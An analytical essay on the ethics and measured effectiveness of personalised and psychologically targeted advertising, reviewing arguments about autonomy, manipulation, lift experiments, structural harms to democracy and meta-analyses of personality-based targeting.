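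Aylsworth imagines two people who get their news from social media. Maya's sites use a psychological profile to stoke her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read a wide range of opinions but keeps returning to a few partisan outlets. The site then shows him ads that subtly suggest reading widely will make him sexier, and he starts to read more widely.

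Both sites appear to be wrong by Crisp's argument. Aylsworth thinks Ricardo might accept what his site did, just as a smoker who visits a hypnotist accepts an irrational means of quitting. But Ricardo might instead be appalled, in which case his desire isn't autonomous. Maya would almost certainly reject the process if she understood it.

Generic and personalised ads can each pass or fail this test. A television commercial that stoked Maya's fears would fail it too, while the ads that helped Ricardo relied on what he had told the site he wanted. But Aylsworth thinks the vast majority of manipulative advertising fails the test, because few people would agree to have desires planted in them for someone else's profit. He also believes that new technology has made people more vulnerable to manipulation.

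The test depends on what someone would think about a process she will probably never see. Aylsworth doesn't say how much she would have to know about it, and someone who accepts the use of her searches may object to the use of her late-night purchases. The firm also has an interest in assuming she would agree.

### Prediction without consent

In *Is it getting too personal*, Holmen (2023) defends the view that personalised and generic advertising are morally alike, using the example of a shop that can't sell its bread maker. The shop could email ads to random addresses, or it could email only people whose data suggest they are likely to buy and display the bread maker more prominently when they visit its website. Holmen argues that the second strategy threatens autonomy no more than the first.

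He sets aside objections based on privacy, harm or unfair exploitation, and assumes that both kinds of advertising are equally likely to deceive. These limits are reasonable in a paper about autonomy, but they mean personalised advertising could be worse overall even if he is right.

Holmen first considers the complaint that firms predict people's preferences without their consent. Suppose a customer always buys lace-up shoes from the same shop. One day he chooses a pair that comes without laces, and the assistant, who remembers his earlier purchases, offers him a selection of laces. The assistant has predicted his preference without asking, and has clearly done nothing wrong. So there can't be a general moral rule against such predictions.

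A critic might limit the rule to predictions by algorithms. Holmen thinks this would be arbitrary without an explanation of how they differ from other predictions. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because anyone making a prediction presumes something about the customer's will, whether or not the prediction is correct.

The shoelace case defeats the general rule, but in that case the customer knows that the assistant has seen his shoes, and he needs the laces. If the assistant had worked out from his purchases that his wife had just left him, and used that moment to sell him an expensive coat, the customer would have a fair complaint. A narrower rule could forbid predictions about what people keep private or when they will decide badly. Holmen argues that objections to the *use* of predictions also rule out too much, but the shoelace case doesn't show that the narrower rule does. He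 would probably reply that the first part of this rule concerns privacy, which he has set aside, and that the second concerns the exploitation of weaknesses, which he discusses separately.

### Information and options

Other critics, including Jeannie Marie Paterson and Eliza Mik, worry that personalised ads keep customers from seeing alternatives. Holmen divides this worry into the *disclosure objection*, that customers know too little about other products to choose well, and the *option objection*, that they have fewer products to choose from.

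He gives two answers to the disclosure objection. The first is that an ad based on good data will probably offer something that suits the customer, since that is partly why firms personalise ads. The second is that autonomy can't require full information, because then hardly anyone would ever make an autonomous choice. For example, someone who knows about 24 bread makers doesn't lose her autonomy because she hasn't heard of the 25th.

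A critic could set a lower standard. Anker holds that sellers owe customers product information that is relevant, sufficient and manageable for the average buyer. Holmen considers extending this standard to information about alternatives. He sees some promise in the idea, but can't think of a plausible standard that only personalised ads would fail. The mattress maker's television commercial, a generic ad, also didn't list rival mattresses.

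As for the objection that personalised ads limit people's options, an ad for one shampoo doesn't stop anyone from buying another. It might still limit a person's ability to act on her aims if it made her believe that no other shampoo existed, but Holmen knows of no evidence that personalised ads have such an extreme effect. They can also add to a person's options by telling her about a product she had never heard of.

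His claim that well-informed ads suit their recipients is the weakest of these answers, because delivery systems predict what people will buy, and people sometimes buy things that don't suit them, as the man with the payday loan may have done. The other answers are convincing. A customer who knows too little about her choices can make that complaint about nearly all advertising.

### The two bread-maker cases

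In Holmen's next example, the ads exploit the anchoring bias. The shop adds a more expensive deluxe bread maker and always shows it first, which makes the ordinary model look cheap. According to Holmen, the retailer Williams-Sonoma used a somewhat similar strategy to sell its bread makers.

In Holmen's Generic\* case, the shop emails the ads to random addresses. In Personalized\*, it sends them to people whose data suggest they are likely to buy a bread maker, and also makes the product more prominent for them on its website. The shop uses the same bias in both cases, and Holmen concludes that if using it undermines autonomy in one, it does so equally in the other.

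Holmen is right about these two cases, but they leave out the practice that most worries Calo and other defenders of the difference view, which is choosing a trick to suit a particular person's weakness. The data in Personalized\* identify people who may want a bread maker, but don't reveal which of them are prone to anchoring, and the shop tries the same trick on everyone. So far, Holmen has compared only two ways of choosing an audience.

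A third case would allow that comparison. Suppose the shop has an irrationality profile of every customer. It shows the deluxe model first to people prone to anchoring, tells people who worry about missing out that only four are left, and tells people who follow the crowd that the bread maker is a best seller. It sends each ad at a time when the recipient tends to be careless.

Suppose that of 1,000 customers, 300 are vulnerable only to anchoring, 300 only to claims of scarcity, 200 only to claims of popularity, and 200 to none of these. The shop in Generic\* can exploit at most 300 people even if it emails everyone. With accurate profiles, it could exploit up to 800.

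Holmen discusses irrationality profiles too. He is inclined to agree that someone who buys because a firm has exploited her profile hasn't made a fully autonomous decision. But he would probably say that the third shop does nothing new to any one customer. The people prone to anchoring fall for the same trick as before. The 300 who worry about scarcity would have fallen for a generic ad that said "Last few remaining", and they will probably see plenty of those over a year.

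This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a personally chosen trick must be a different kind of wrong. It doesn't remove the difference in frequency, because the third shop needs far fewer ads to find each person's weakness. Generic advertisers also have no comparable way to choose the moment when each customer is careless.

### Knowing that a bias is being used, and knowing which one

Holmen then asks whether personalised ads conceal more than generic ads do. He distinguishes two kinds of transparency, using terms from Bovens. As Holmen uses them, an ad has *token interference transparency* if people know that it may be an attempt to exploit their biases, for instance because the seller has said so. It has *type interference transparency* if they can tell which bias it is meant to exploit.

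Holmen finds no difference between generic and personalised ads in the first kind of transparency, because a shop could attach the same announcement to either, though advertisers seldom do. He also expects personalised ads to exploit the same kinds of bias as generic ads, so a customer who recognises the trick in "Only four left" on a poster should be able to recognise it on her phone.

Yeung's work suggests the objection that the models behind a hypernudge may be too complex for anyone to discover which bias they are exploiting. Holmen replies by imagining an algorithm that rewrites an advertisement to appeal to one or more of a hundred human biases and then sends it to random people. The recipients would know as little about how it works as they would if it had used their data. Holmen concludes that the algorithm's design, not personalisation, causes the opacity.

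The example shows that an ad can be opaque without being personalised. But it may show only that opacity matters more than personalisation, and people would then still have a strong objection to opaque personalised ads. Holmen could accept this, since the same objection would apply to his random algorithm, and he claims only that personalisation adds nothing by itself.

His answer is less helpful for judging the ads people actually see. A shop can send the same email to random addresses without a complex model, but Meta's delivery system needs one to predict how each person will respond. If opacity is what people should object to, personalised advertising has a lot of it.

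Holmen's two kinds of transparency also don't cover why an ad reached a particular person. With his random algorithm the reason is chance, but the mattress ad reached the woman because of something in her data, and she wouldn't learn what it was by recognising the caption's appeal to scarcity.

Holmen could answer that she doesn't need to know, because someone who recognises an appeal to scarcity can discount it at any hour. That may be true when she is alert, but a firm that targets tired people is counting on them not to stop and think. He could also say that a lender can exploit tired viewers by buying television time after midnight, though those adverts would miss someone who is most tired at three in the afternoon.

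### How many people an ad exploits

Holmen accepts that if personalised ads led to more violations of autonomy, as Calo feared, this would be a good reason to consider them morally worse. He adds that nobody yet knows whether firms can build and use irrationality profiles well enough to cause this.

Holmen also suggests that personalised ads might provoke a backlash. He cites research by Tami Kim and colleagues, who found that ads became less effective when people recognised that firms had used their personal information in ways they considered inappropriate. People might react even more strongly to an ad based on their psychological weaknesses. But they would first have to recognise that it was, and Holmen admits that they might not. He hopes new transparency requirements would help them recognise it, so the protection he describes may depend on regulation.

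His concession makes the parity view depend on the facts. Personalised ads may use the same biases as generic ads and conceal them no better, but he has given a reason to judge them more harshly if they exploit more people. This explains why he concludes only that personalisation does not *currently* seem to make advertising a greater threat to autonomy.

Holmen could still argue that the wrong is the same however often it occurs. A higher rate of exploitation also does not guarantee a higher total. A television campaign that reached ten million people and exploited 1% of them would exploit 100,000, while a personalised campaign that reached one million and exploited 5% would exploit 50,000.

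The rate is more useful than the total, though, for anyone deciding how wary to be. In this example, someone who sees the personalised ad faces five times the risk of someone who sees the television ad. Personalised campaigns might also exploit the same vulnerable people repeatedly, which would be worse for them than an occasional lapse. Holmen's arguments don't rule out either possibility.

### Three options for critics

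Holmen thinks his arguments leave defenders of the difference view with three options, none of them attractive:

1. They can insist that cases like Personalized\* are intuitively worse, whatever the analysis shows. Holmen considers this weak, because an intuition needs some further argument to support it.
2. They can hold that Generic\* and Personalized\* both undermine autonomy. They would then have to explain why other influences on choice, such as the way a shop arranges its interior, usually seem harmless.
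3. They can deny that either case undermines autonomy. Since most people would still find something wrong in both, critics would need to explain that feeling in some other way. Holmen mentions one possible factor, which is that personalised ads often make people uneasy and so may cause more harm.

He doesn't choose between them. Crisp had already taken something like the second option, since he condemned persuasive advertising whoever received it. Arrington was closer to the third, though he allowed that some advertisements violate autonomy.

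Aylsworth's test makes the second option more attractive than Holmen suggests. Most shoppers would accept a baker putting the best loaves in the window, even if they bought one on impulse, but few would accept a shop using their unconscious fears to sell them a bread maker. Critics can therefore use the test to condemn some generic advertising without condemning all of it.

Defenders of the difference view can agree that both kinds of advertising sometimes exploit people, but make the empirical claim that personalised ads do it more often. Holmen's list also omits this argument, although his own concession allows it.

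## The case that targeting is too weak, and the case that the harm is collective

Holmen concedes that personalised ads would be worse if they exploited more people, but this matters little if the ads hardly ever work. Some sceptics think digital advertising changes too few decisions to count as manipulation, and that critics have taken their idea of its power from the industry's own sales talk. White (2024) defends a version of this view in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*. He argues against what he calls the control argument, which holds that apps and ads capture people's attention automatically and so take away their control over it.

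White's case rests partly on psychology. Researchers used to divide attention into the kind people direct themselves and the kind that a bright or sudden stimulus captures. They have since added influences that fit neither category, such as past experience, mood and motivation, so whether an ad attracts attention depends partly on the viewer.

The following evidence comes largely from Tim Hwang, who argued in his book *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that most targeted ads fail. White reports that about a third of clicks on display ads are fraudulent or accidental. In a 2009 study, around 8% of users made 85% of the clicks. White adds that most clicks come from loyal customers who would probably have bought the product anyway. In a 2013 study of over a million customers, online advertising barely affected people between 20 and 40.

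Clicks are a poor measure of whether an ad works, though. Some come from bots, and someone can ignore a mattress ad on her phone and buy the mattress in a shop a week later. To measure an ad's effect, a researcher has to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't.

### Experiments on whether ads work

eBay did this in 2012 by switching off some of its search ads, in experiments that the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis published in 2015. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, nearly everyone who would have clicked on the ad clicked on the free link instead. It then stopped its Google search ads in roughly a third of the United States, and sales there hardly fell. The ads did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have come anyway. The result doesn't transfer easily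 to the mattress maker, because few firms are as well known as eBay and a search ad reaches someone who is already looking for something.

The experiments also showed that comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can overstate the ad's effect. The problem is worse on social media because the delivery system selects people who are likely to act. Suppose that 3% of the women who see the mattress ad buy the mattress, compared with 1% of those who don't see it. The ad appears to have tripled sales. But if 2.8% of the women who saw the ad would have bought the mattress anyway, the ad raised sales among them by only 7%. Marketers call this 7% increase the lift.

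Statisticians can try to correct for the difference between the two groups. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019) checked such corrections against 15 randomised experiments at Facebook, with 500 million observations, and found that they often gave the wrong answer. *Close Enough?* repeated the test with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about users. For outcomes close to a sale, the median lift in the experiments was 6%, while the median error of the corrected estimates was 62 percentage points, which could turn a true lift of 6% into a reported 68%.

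These findings support the sceptics' complaint about sales claims. An advertiser who hasn't run an experiment may be paying a platform to find people who were about to buy anyway. The estimated action rate in Meta's auction has the same limitation, because it is the predicted chance that someone will act after seeing the ad, not how much the ad changes that chance. The man whose predicted chance of borrowing rises to 2% on the 24th might have gone to a lender that evening whatever appeared in his feed.

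But the same experiments count against the stronger claim that online ads don't work. The median lift was 19% for outcomes midway to a purchase and 28% for those at the start, such as visiting a page. Even a 6% lift in sales can be worth a lot to a large retailer.

It is hard to establish whether advertising is worth its cost. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, because purchases vary so much from person to person, often with a standard deviation ten times the average, while an ad costs very little per person.

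Suppose a shop's customers spend an average of $10 each during a campaign, with a standard deviation of $100, because most buy nothing and a few buy furniture. The ads cost 20 cents per person and the shop keeps half of any extra spending as profit, so they must raise average spending by 40 cents to break even. The shop shows the ads to 500,000 customers and withholds them from another 500,000. The standard error of the difference between the groups is:

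$100 × √(2 ÷ 500,000) = $0.20

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 40 cents either side of the result. If the shop measures a gain of 40 cents, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from nothing, which would mean it wasted its whole budget, to 80 cents, which would mean it doubled its money. The shop would need 100 million customers to make the interval ten times narrower.

An experiment that finds no clear effect may therefore have missed a profitable one, so sceptics can't treat such results as proof that ads fail. The industry's uncorrected sales figures don't prove that ads work either.

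All this evidence is also ageing. Even the Facebook experiments predate the large prediction model that Meta introduced in 2025 and advertisers' widespread use of AI to write captions. Newer systems may have larger effects, but Meta's growing revenue doesn't prove it. The philosophers Benn and Lazar point out in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022) that big platforms hold so much of people's attention that advertisers would need them even if ads no longer used personal data.

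### Whether the ethical case needs ads to work

Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, reply that sceptics are attacking a straw man. They argue that the idea of advertising as "mind control" comes from popular media, such as the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma*, and not from research on ethics. Ethicists care about how a technology influences people and whose interests it serves, so a very effective system could be acceptable, and one that fails to influence people could still do harm.

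For example, the mattress maker might reach a woman by using searches she never expected an advertiser to learn about. Her objection to that use of her data is just as strong if she ignores the ad. Susser and Grimaldi also cite the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who notes that completely ineffective ads can irritate people, make them spend time looking for ad blockers and make them distrust sellers.

They accept that the evidence on effectiveness is mixed, but think researchers have mostly measured the wrong things. Researchers tend to record clicks, stated intentions to buy, or how long someone looks at an ad. Few check whether people know that an ad targets them, regret or return what they bought, or feel used when a researcher explains how the targeting worked.

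This reply works for privacy and nuisance but less well for manipulation, because Susser's own earlier definition counts influence as manipulation only if it succeeds. A lender that tries to exploit a frightened man and fails has arguably behaved badly, but it hasn't manipulated him. So the sceptics are still right that nobody can work out how many people advertising manipulates from the number of ads, the detail of the profiles or the size of the platforms' profits. White himself thinks automated influence is harmful, but he looks for the harm in its effect on people's values.

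Even if targeted ads rarely succeed, those that do may still control people. Douglas and De Marco (2024), in *Do AI systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others?*, describe a range from subliminal advertising, which seems wrong, to accurate, balanced information, which seems fine. They ask where between these influence becomes worrying, and whether AI-based microtargeting (aiming ads at very small groups or individuals) makes worrying influence more likely.

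Whether targeted ads control people depends on what "control" means. Arrington required a controller to ensure that everything necessary for the act was in place, which is close to requiring that an ad reliably produce a purchase. A lift of 6% falls far short of that. Crisp's definition concerns how the ad produces the purchase. On his view, an ad controls someone if it makes her act for reasons she couldn't accept as good ones, even if it does this to only one viewer in a thousand. The experiments on lift are therefore strong evidence against control in Arrington's sense, but almost no evidence about whether ads control people in Crisp's sense.

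Of the methods in this range, subliminal ones may matter least in practice. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026), a commentary on AI agents that negotiate with people, finds little evidence in current psychology that subliminal techniques are a powerful way to control behaviour. An AI system could more plausibly learn which arguments appeal to a person, flatter her, create a sense of urgency or stress some facts over others. She could see and understand all of this and still be influenced. These methods belong in the grey area, and evidence that ads have small effects can't show which of these methods are acceptable.

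### From individual complaints to social structures

Benn and Lazar agree with the sceptics that targeted ads have little effect on most people who see them. But they still think automated influence, which includes search results, news feeds and recommendations as well as ads, is a serious political problem. In their view, critics have relied too much on "interactional" objections, which concern what a company does to a particular person and rest on claims she can make on her own behalf. "Structural" objections concern the arrangements that result from millions of these interactions, and how those arrangements distribute power, knowledge and resources. Benn and Lazar compare the two kinds of objection about privacy, exploitation and manipulation.

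**Privacy.** A company could guess a man's sexuality from his tastes in music, podcasts and websites, much as Target guessed which customers were pregnant. He may feel that this violates his right to control his data. Benn and Lazar doubt that he has such a right over ordinary records of his behaviour, because he and the website produced them together. They also deny that drawing a reasonable conclusion from properly obtained facts is wrong in itself.

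He might say that he never validly agreed to any of this. Benn and Lazar think he is right, because the data other people share leaves him little choice. Once about a fifth of the population shares its data, the company may be able to make similar guesses about the rest from things they can't avoid revealing, such as the browser they use. If he chooses a more private service, he puts up with its drawbacks and gains almost no privacy. His only real alternative is to stay off the internet, which isn't a reasonable option for most people, so his agreement doesn't count for much.

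This argument is strong because it explains why giving each person more control over her own data would not solve the problem. The structural objection is that advertising gives companies a reason to record more and more of life, through televisions, speakers and doorbells as well as websites. Whoever can combine these records gains power over people who see only their own small part. Benn and Lazar's example is Uber's "God View", which showed the location of everyone using an Uber and which the company's founder displayed as a party trick. Governments can also obtain such records, including data they could never have collected openly without an outcry.

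Benn and Lazar say a company exploits people if it takes advantage of an imbalance in knowledge, power or resources to get terms those people would never accept on a more equal footing. It is hard to show that a platform does this to any one user, because her data is worth almost nothing alone and she gets search, maps and email in return. Benn and Lazar imagine millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw, and every piece has many duplicates. A collector buys a full set without mentioning what the finished puzzle is worth, then spends a great deal on assembling it, so no individual seller has much to complain about.

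The sellers as a group have a better complaint, because the collector couldn't have made the puzzle without them. Users and platforms similarly create a surplus of wealth, knowledge and power together, but the platforms decide how to use it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, executives at Apple and Google, rather than elected officials, decided how to weigh privacy against public health in using location and contact data. Benn and Lazar argue that users would demand a larger share and more say if they could bargain together. That seems right, but the complaint is about who benefits from the data, so it would apply equally to a company that never used the data to sell anything.

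Benn and Lazar say that influence is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose among her options in ways that advance her goals. Unlike Susser and colleagues, they think this can happen openly. Tailoring a message to a person's weakness would qualify, but they note that advertisers have always used cognitive biases, so the practice differs little from other advertising. This is close to the parity view. They also think manipulation is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a worse choice. They think targeted ads are usually unlikely to succeed and usually don't lead to very bad choices.

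Their evidence suggests that people are harder to sway when more is at stake. This may be true of most buyers, but the man who can't pay his rent might be an exception, because he faces a high-stakes decision when he may be least able to think it through.

### A shift of 0.1 percentage points

The structural version of the objection concerns what Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation. An intervention that is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour can still change the behaviour of a large group. Suppose that ads on a platform raise the average voter's chance of supporting a ballot measure by 0.1 percentage points. She would never notice the difference, but across 100 million voters the ads change 100,000 decisions. If all those people would otherwise have voted no, the margin moves by 200,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. A measure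 that would have lost by 150,000 votes passes by 50,000.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) applies similar reasoning to the small effects it found, although it measured how persuasive people found a message, not how they voted.

An outsider would struggle to detect the shift. In an evenly divided electorate, a researcher would need about two million people in each of two groups to just distinguish a difference of 0.1 percentage points from chance. A large platform could run that experiment on its own users, but hardly anyone else could. Benn and Lazar compare this to a private company that alone can test the water supply for a contaminant and doesn't share the results. They may overestimate what advertisers know, since the retailers Lewis and Rao studied could learn little from their campaigns, but the comparison fits the platforms better.

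Benn and Lazar don't think stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs the individuals it affects. Suppose a campaign tries a trick on 1,000 people and it works on one. The other 999 can complain only that the campaign tried something that was unlikely to work on them and didn't. The person it worked on has only a slightly stronger complaint, since the campaign treated her exactly as it treated the others. Her complaint must therefore be weaker than that of someone a manipulator was almost certain to sway.

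This is persuasive about disrespect, one of the two wrongs that Benn and Lazar find in manipulation. The other is damage to a person's autonomy, which they accept is the same whatever the odds were. Someone tricked into borrowing at 1,500% a year may reasonably care more about the damage than about how likely it was.

Benn and Lazar also assume that the campaign has about the same small chance of swaying each person, but an average can't show that. The same 100,000 votes could come from 200,000 suggestible people, each with a 50% chance of being swayed, while the ads had no effect on the other 99.8 million. By Benn and Lazar's own standard, those 200,000 people would have a serious individual complaint. The sceptics have the same problem, because a low average lift is compatible with a large effect on a small group. Measuring more people wouldn't solve this unless researchers also compared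 the effects on different kinds of people.

### Whether broadcasters already had this power

A television commercial that reached 100 million people and swayed one in a thousand changed 100,000 decisions. When a few networks had most of the audience, their owners could choose who bought airtime. Political campaigns could also buy local slots to concentrate on places where the vote was close. The power to slightly influence a population is therefore much older than profiling, and any objection to private control of it applies to broadcasting too.

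Unlike targeted advertising, broadcast advertising is public. Millions of people saw the same commercial, so a rival could answer it and a journalist could check it. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, argue that online targeting isolates consumers from one another, which makes even sophisticated ones vulnerable and damages public debate. If the mattress maker has fifty captions, the woman with the sore back can't easily find out what it has promised her neighbour. A politician could promise lower taxes to one voter and higher spending to another, and neither would see the contradiction.

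Platforms also have more control than television stations over who sees which ads. A station could refuse a commercial or move it to a worse slot, but it couldn't choose individual viewers. A platform could help one campaign without altering any ads, by adjusting the predictions that determine which ads win the auction. Rival campaigns may cancel out each other's efforts, but no advertiser can undo a change to the auction by spending more.

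Neither difference depends on the ads exploiting anyone's weakness. A platform that showed only accurate ads, but showed many more of them for one candidate, would have the same power over the election result. "Stochastic manipulation" is therefore a misleading name for some of Benn and Lazar's concerns. They mention that Amazon's Prime badge may steer each shopper to a product that suits her, while the purchases together help drive Amazon's competitors out of business. They would say that this takes advantage of shoppers' inability to coordinate. But it is odd to call a shopper manipulated when she got what she wanted at a good price, and simpler to say that Amazon has too much market power.

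### Why Benn and Lazar call it a crisis of legitimacy

Benn and Lazar conclude that the underlying problem is that platforms hold power over users without legitimacy. Because platforms are private businesses, they can justify that power only by users' consent. Their argument about privacy implies that this consent does little to justify it, since one person's refusal makes almost no difference.

The obvious remedies tend to concentrate the power further. A platform could manage people's privacy choices for them and keep out third parties, but its own access to their data would still be practically unlimited. It could promote accurate information over whatever holds people's attention, but then it would be deciding what counts as accurate. Benn and Lazar think giving governments the same access would be even worse, because governments already have so much power over their citizens. They think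 society needs new forms of collective self-government for digital life, but they don't describe any in detail.

People tend to think that targeted messages sway others but not themselves, and anyone who sees her political opponents as puppets has little reason to argue with them in good faith. Benn and Lazar think this belief harms democracy even when it exaggerates the messages' power. If they are right, critics who overstate the power of targeted advertising add to the harm.

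## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

The experiments on lift show whether an ad worked, but an ad can work even if tailoring contributed nothing. Measuring what tailoring adds requires comparing a message tailored to its reader with a generic message or one tailored to somebody else.

The answer also depends on what the message is tailored to. A shop can advertise mattresses to a woman because she has been looking at them. It can also guess from her data that she is an introvert and show her a caption about quiet evenings at home. The second approach is psychological targeting, which means inferring a person's personality from digital traces and matching the message to it.

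### Facebook ads for introverts and extraverts

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence for psychological targeting. It describes three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers relied on Likes, which users click to show an interest in a page or topic. In a database of millions of users' Likes and personality test scores, people who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" tended to be introverts, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts. The researchers could therefore reach a relatively introverted or extraverted audience by aiming ads at people with one set of Likes or the other.

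The first campaign, for a British beauty retailer, showed extraverted and introverted women ads designed for one personality type or the other. Of the roughly 1.58 million women who saw an ad matching their personality, 238 bought something, compared with 152 of the roughly 1.55 million who saw a mismatched ad. Women who saw a matching ad were therefore 54% more likely to buy, a difference of about five purchases per 100,000 women.

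The paper's summary reports "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases", but these figures come from different campaigns. The purchases figure comes from the beauty retailer's campaign, where matching had no effect on clicks. The clicks figure comes from a crossword app's campaign, which had ads for people high or low in openness to experience (roughly, a taste for novelty over convention). Matching raised the odds of a click by 38% and of an installation by 31%. Nearly all of the gain in installations came from people low in openness, who installed the app more than twice as often after a matching ad as after a mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after the mismatched ad, though that difference could be due to chance.

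Both campaigns compared a matching ad with one meant for the opposite personality. This probably overstates the benefit of tailoring, because an advertiser who doesn't tailor would normally use a generic ad. The third campaign came closer to comparing a tailored ad with a generic one. The makers of a puzzle game already aimed their ads at players of similar games, who turned out to be rather introverted. The researchers compared the company's usual ad, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a new one, "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The new ad raised the odds of installation by 15%. Part of the gain may have come from its being a better ad for anyone, although Matz and colleagues report evidence that this doesn't explain all of it.

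Eckles and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2018. Facebook's delivery system chose which members of each audience saw an ad, so the people who saw the matching and mismatched ads may have differed from the start. Suppose that a tenth of the women in an audience are keen on make-up and have a 0.1% chance of buying, while the others have a 0.01% chance, whichever ad they see. If one ad reaches a representative sample of these women, 0.019% of them will buy. If the delivery system shows another ad to a group in which 30% are keen, 0.037% will buy. The second ad will appear almost twice as persuasive only because more of the women who saw it were already keen on make-up.

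In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies but thought them unlikely to explain these results. They have a point, because the system would have had to find better customers for the introvert ad among introverts and for the extravert ad among extraverts. A general preference for one ad would not produce that pattern. But the system could have done this if it learned from early responses which women each ad suited.

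Later evidence shows that the problem is common. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers compared versions of a campaign on Meta's platforms. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, so they could compare audiences on far more characteristics than outsiders can see. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences for the two versions differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, 0.16% of the differences were that large. Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by using identical settings for both versions, but only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest standard.

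To judge whether ads manipulate people, we need to know whether a gain in sales comes from the wording or from the choice of audience, because finding a woman who was already going to buy lipstick is different from persuading her to buy it. An advertiser may not care about the difference, since the sales are the same. The 2017 campaigns provide evidence about purchases, which few later studies do, but they don't establish how much the matched wording contributed.

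### Why two recent reviews seem to disagree

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, appear to reach opposite conclusions. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalised ads are generally more effective than generic ones at changing attitudes and intentions. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, reviewed 41 studies and found that the effect of psychological targeting approaches zero once they allow for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation.

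The reviews cover different practices. Yeo and colleagues include ads based on any personal data, such as browsing history. Perla and colleagues look just at psychological targeting, which works only if software can infer someone's personality from her data and a message written for that personality then influences her. They find that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variance in personality, and that messages tailored to personality have negligible effects on behaviour. Studies that reported high accuracy in predicting personality tended to be less rigorous. For instance, a model looks more accurate than it is if researchers test it on people whose data they used to build it.

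Studies also measure different outcomes. Attitudes and intentions are easier to change than purchases, and someone who says she would probably buy a mattress often won't. So personalised ads could reliably make a better impression even if psychological targeting hardly affects what people do.

Yeo and colleagues also found a "modest" effect, according to MediaCat's *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*, and it depended on the kind of experiment. Ads that used participants' real data, such as their searches, had a clear advantage. There was none in experiments where people were asked to imagine a personalised ad, or in those on political and charity ads. The Journal of Advertising Research's *How Persuasive Is Personalized Advertising*, a podcast episode with Yeo, adds that covert personalisation, such as using browsing history without saying so, tends to work better than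 overt personalisation, such as putting the customer's name in the ad.

The covert ads may have done better because they were covert, which would support Bovens's remark that such techniques work best in the dark. Or they may have done better because they used more informative data, since a shop can learn a good deal about what someone wants from her browsing history but nothing from her first name. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to show people the same ad with and without a note about the data behind it.

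Yeo and colleagues attribute the advantage of personalised ads to people's sense that the ads were relevant to them. How intrusive people found the ads did not explain how well they worked, which is evidence against Holmen's hope that a backlash might protect people. The relevance finding gives some support to his claim that ads based on good data tend to suit the customer, but it is weak evidence. People may call an ad relevant because they already like it, and the man who saw a loan ad four days before payday would probably have found it very relevant whether or not the loan suited him.

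### What a weak guess about personality is worth

It is possible to work out roughly how much an advertiser gains from a guess that explains 5% of the variance. The correlation between the predicted and the real trait is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22, where 0 would be useless and 1 perfect. If both follow a bell curve, the share of people whom the prediction puts on the correct side of the median is:

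Share = ½ + arcsin(correlation) ÷ π

For a correlation of 0.22, this gives about 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Suppose a caption that fits someone's personality raises their chance of buying by x, and one written for the opposite personality lowers it by x. The chance then rises by x for 57% of people and falls by x for 43%, so the average gain is 0.14x, about a seventh of what perfect knowledge would bring.

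Suppose the mattress maker shows ads to 100,000 women, and 1,000 of them (1%) would buy after seeing a neutral caption. A caption that fits raises the rate to 1.1%, and one that doesn't fit lowers it to 0.9%. If the company always knew which caption fit, it would sell 1,100 mattresses. The table shows what it gains with less accurate predictions.

| Variance explained | Correlation | Women on the correct side of the median | Average gain | Extra sales per 100,000 women |
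|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 57% | 0.14x | 14 |
| 12% | 0.34 | 61% | 0.22x | 22 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 67% | 0.33x | 33 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 75% | 0.50x | 50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00x | 100 |

The second row uses the correlation of 0.34 from *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, an earlier meta-analysis of predictions from Facebook data. This correlation is considerably more favourable than the estimate by Perla and colleagues, but the advertiser still loses more than three-quarters of the possible gain.

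An advertiser can gain more per person by targeting only people with extreme scores, as Matz and colleagues did by choosing the Likes with the highest and lowest averages. With a correlation of 0.22, the predictions put about 66% of the people in their top and bottom tenths on the correct side, so the average gain rises to 0.31x. But those tenths contain only 20,000 of the 100,000 women, so the company would make about six extra sales instead of 14.

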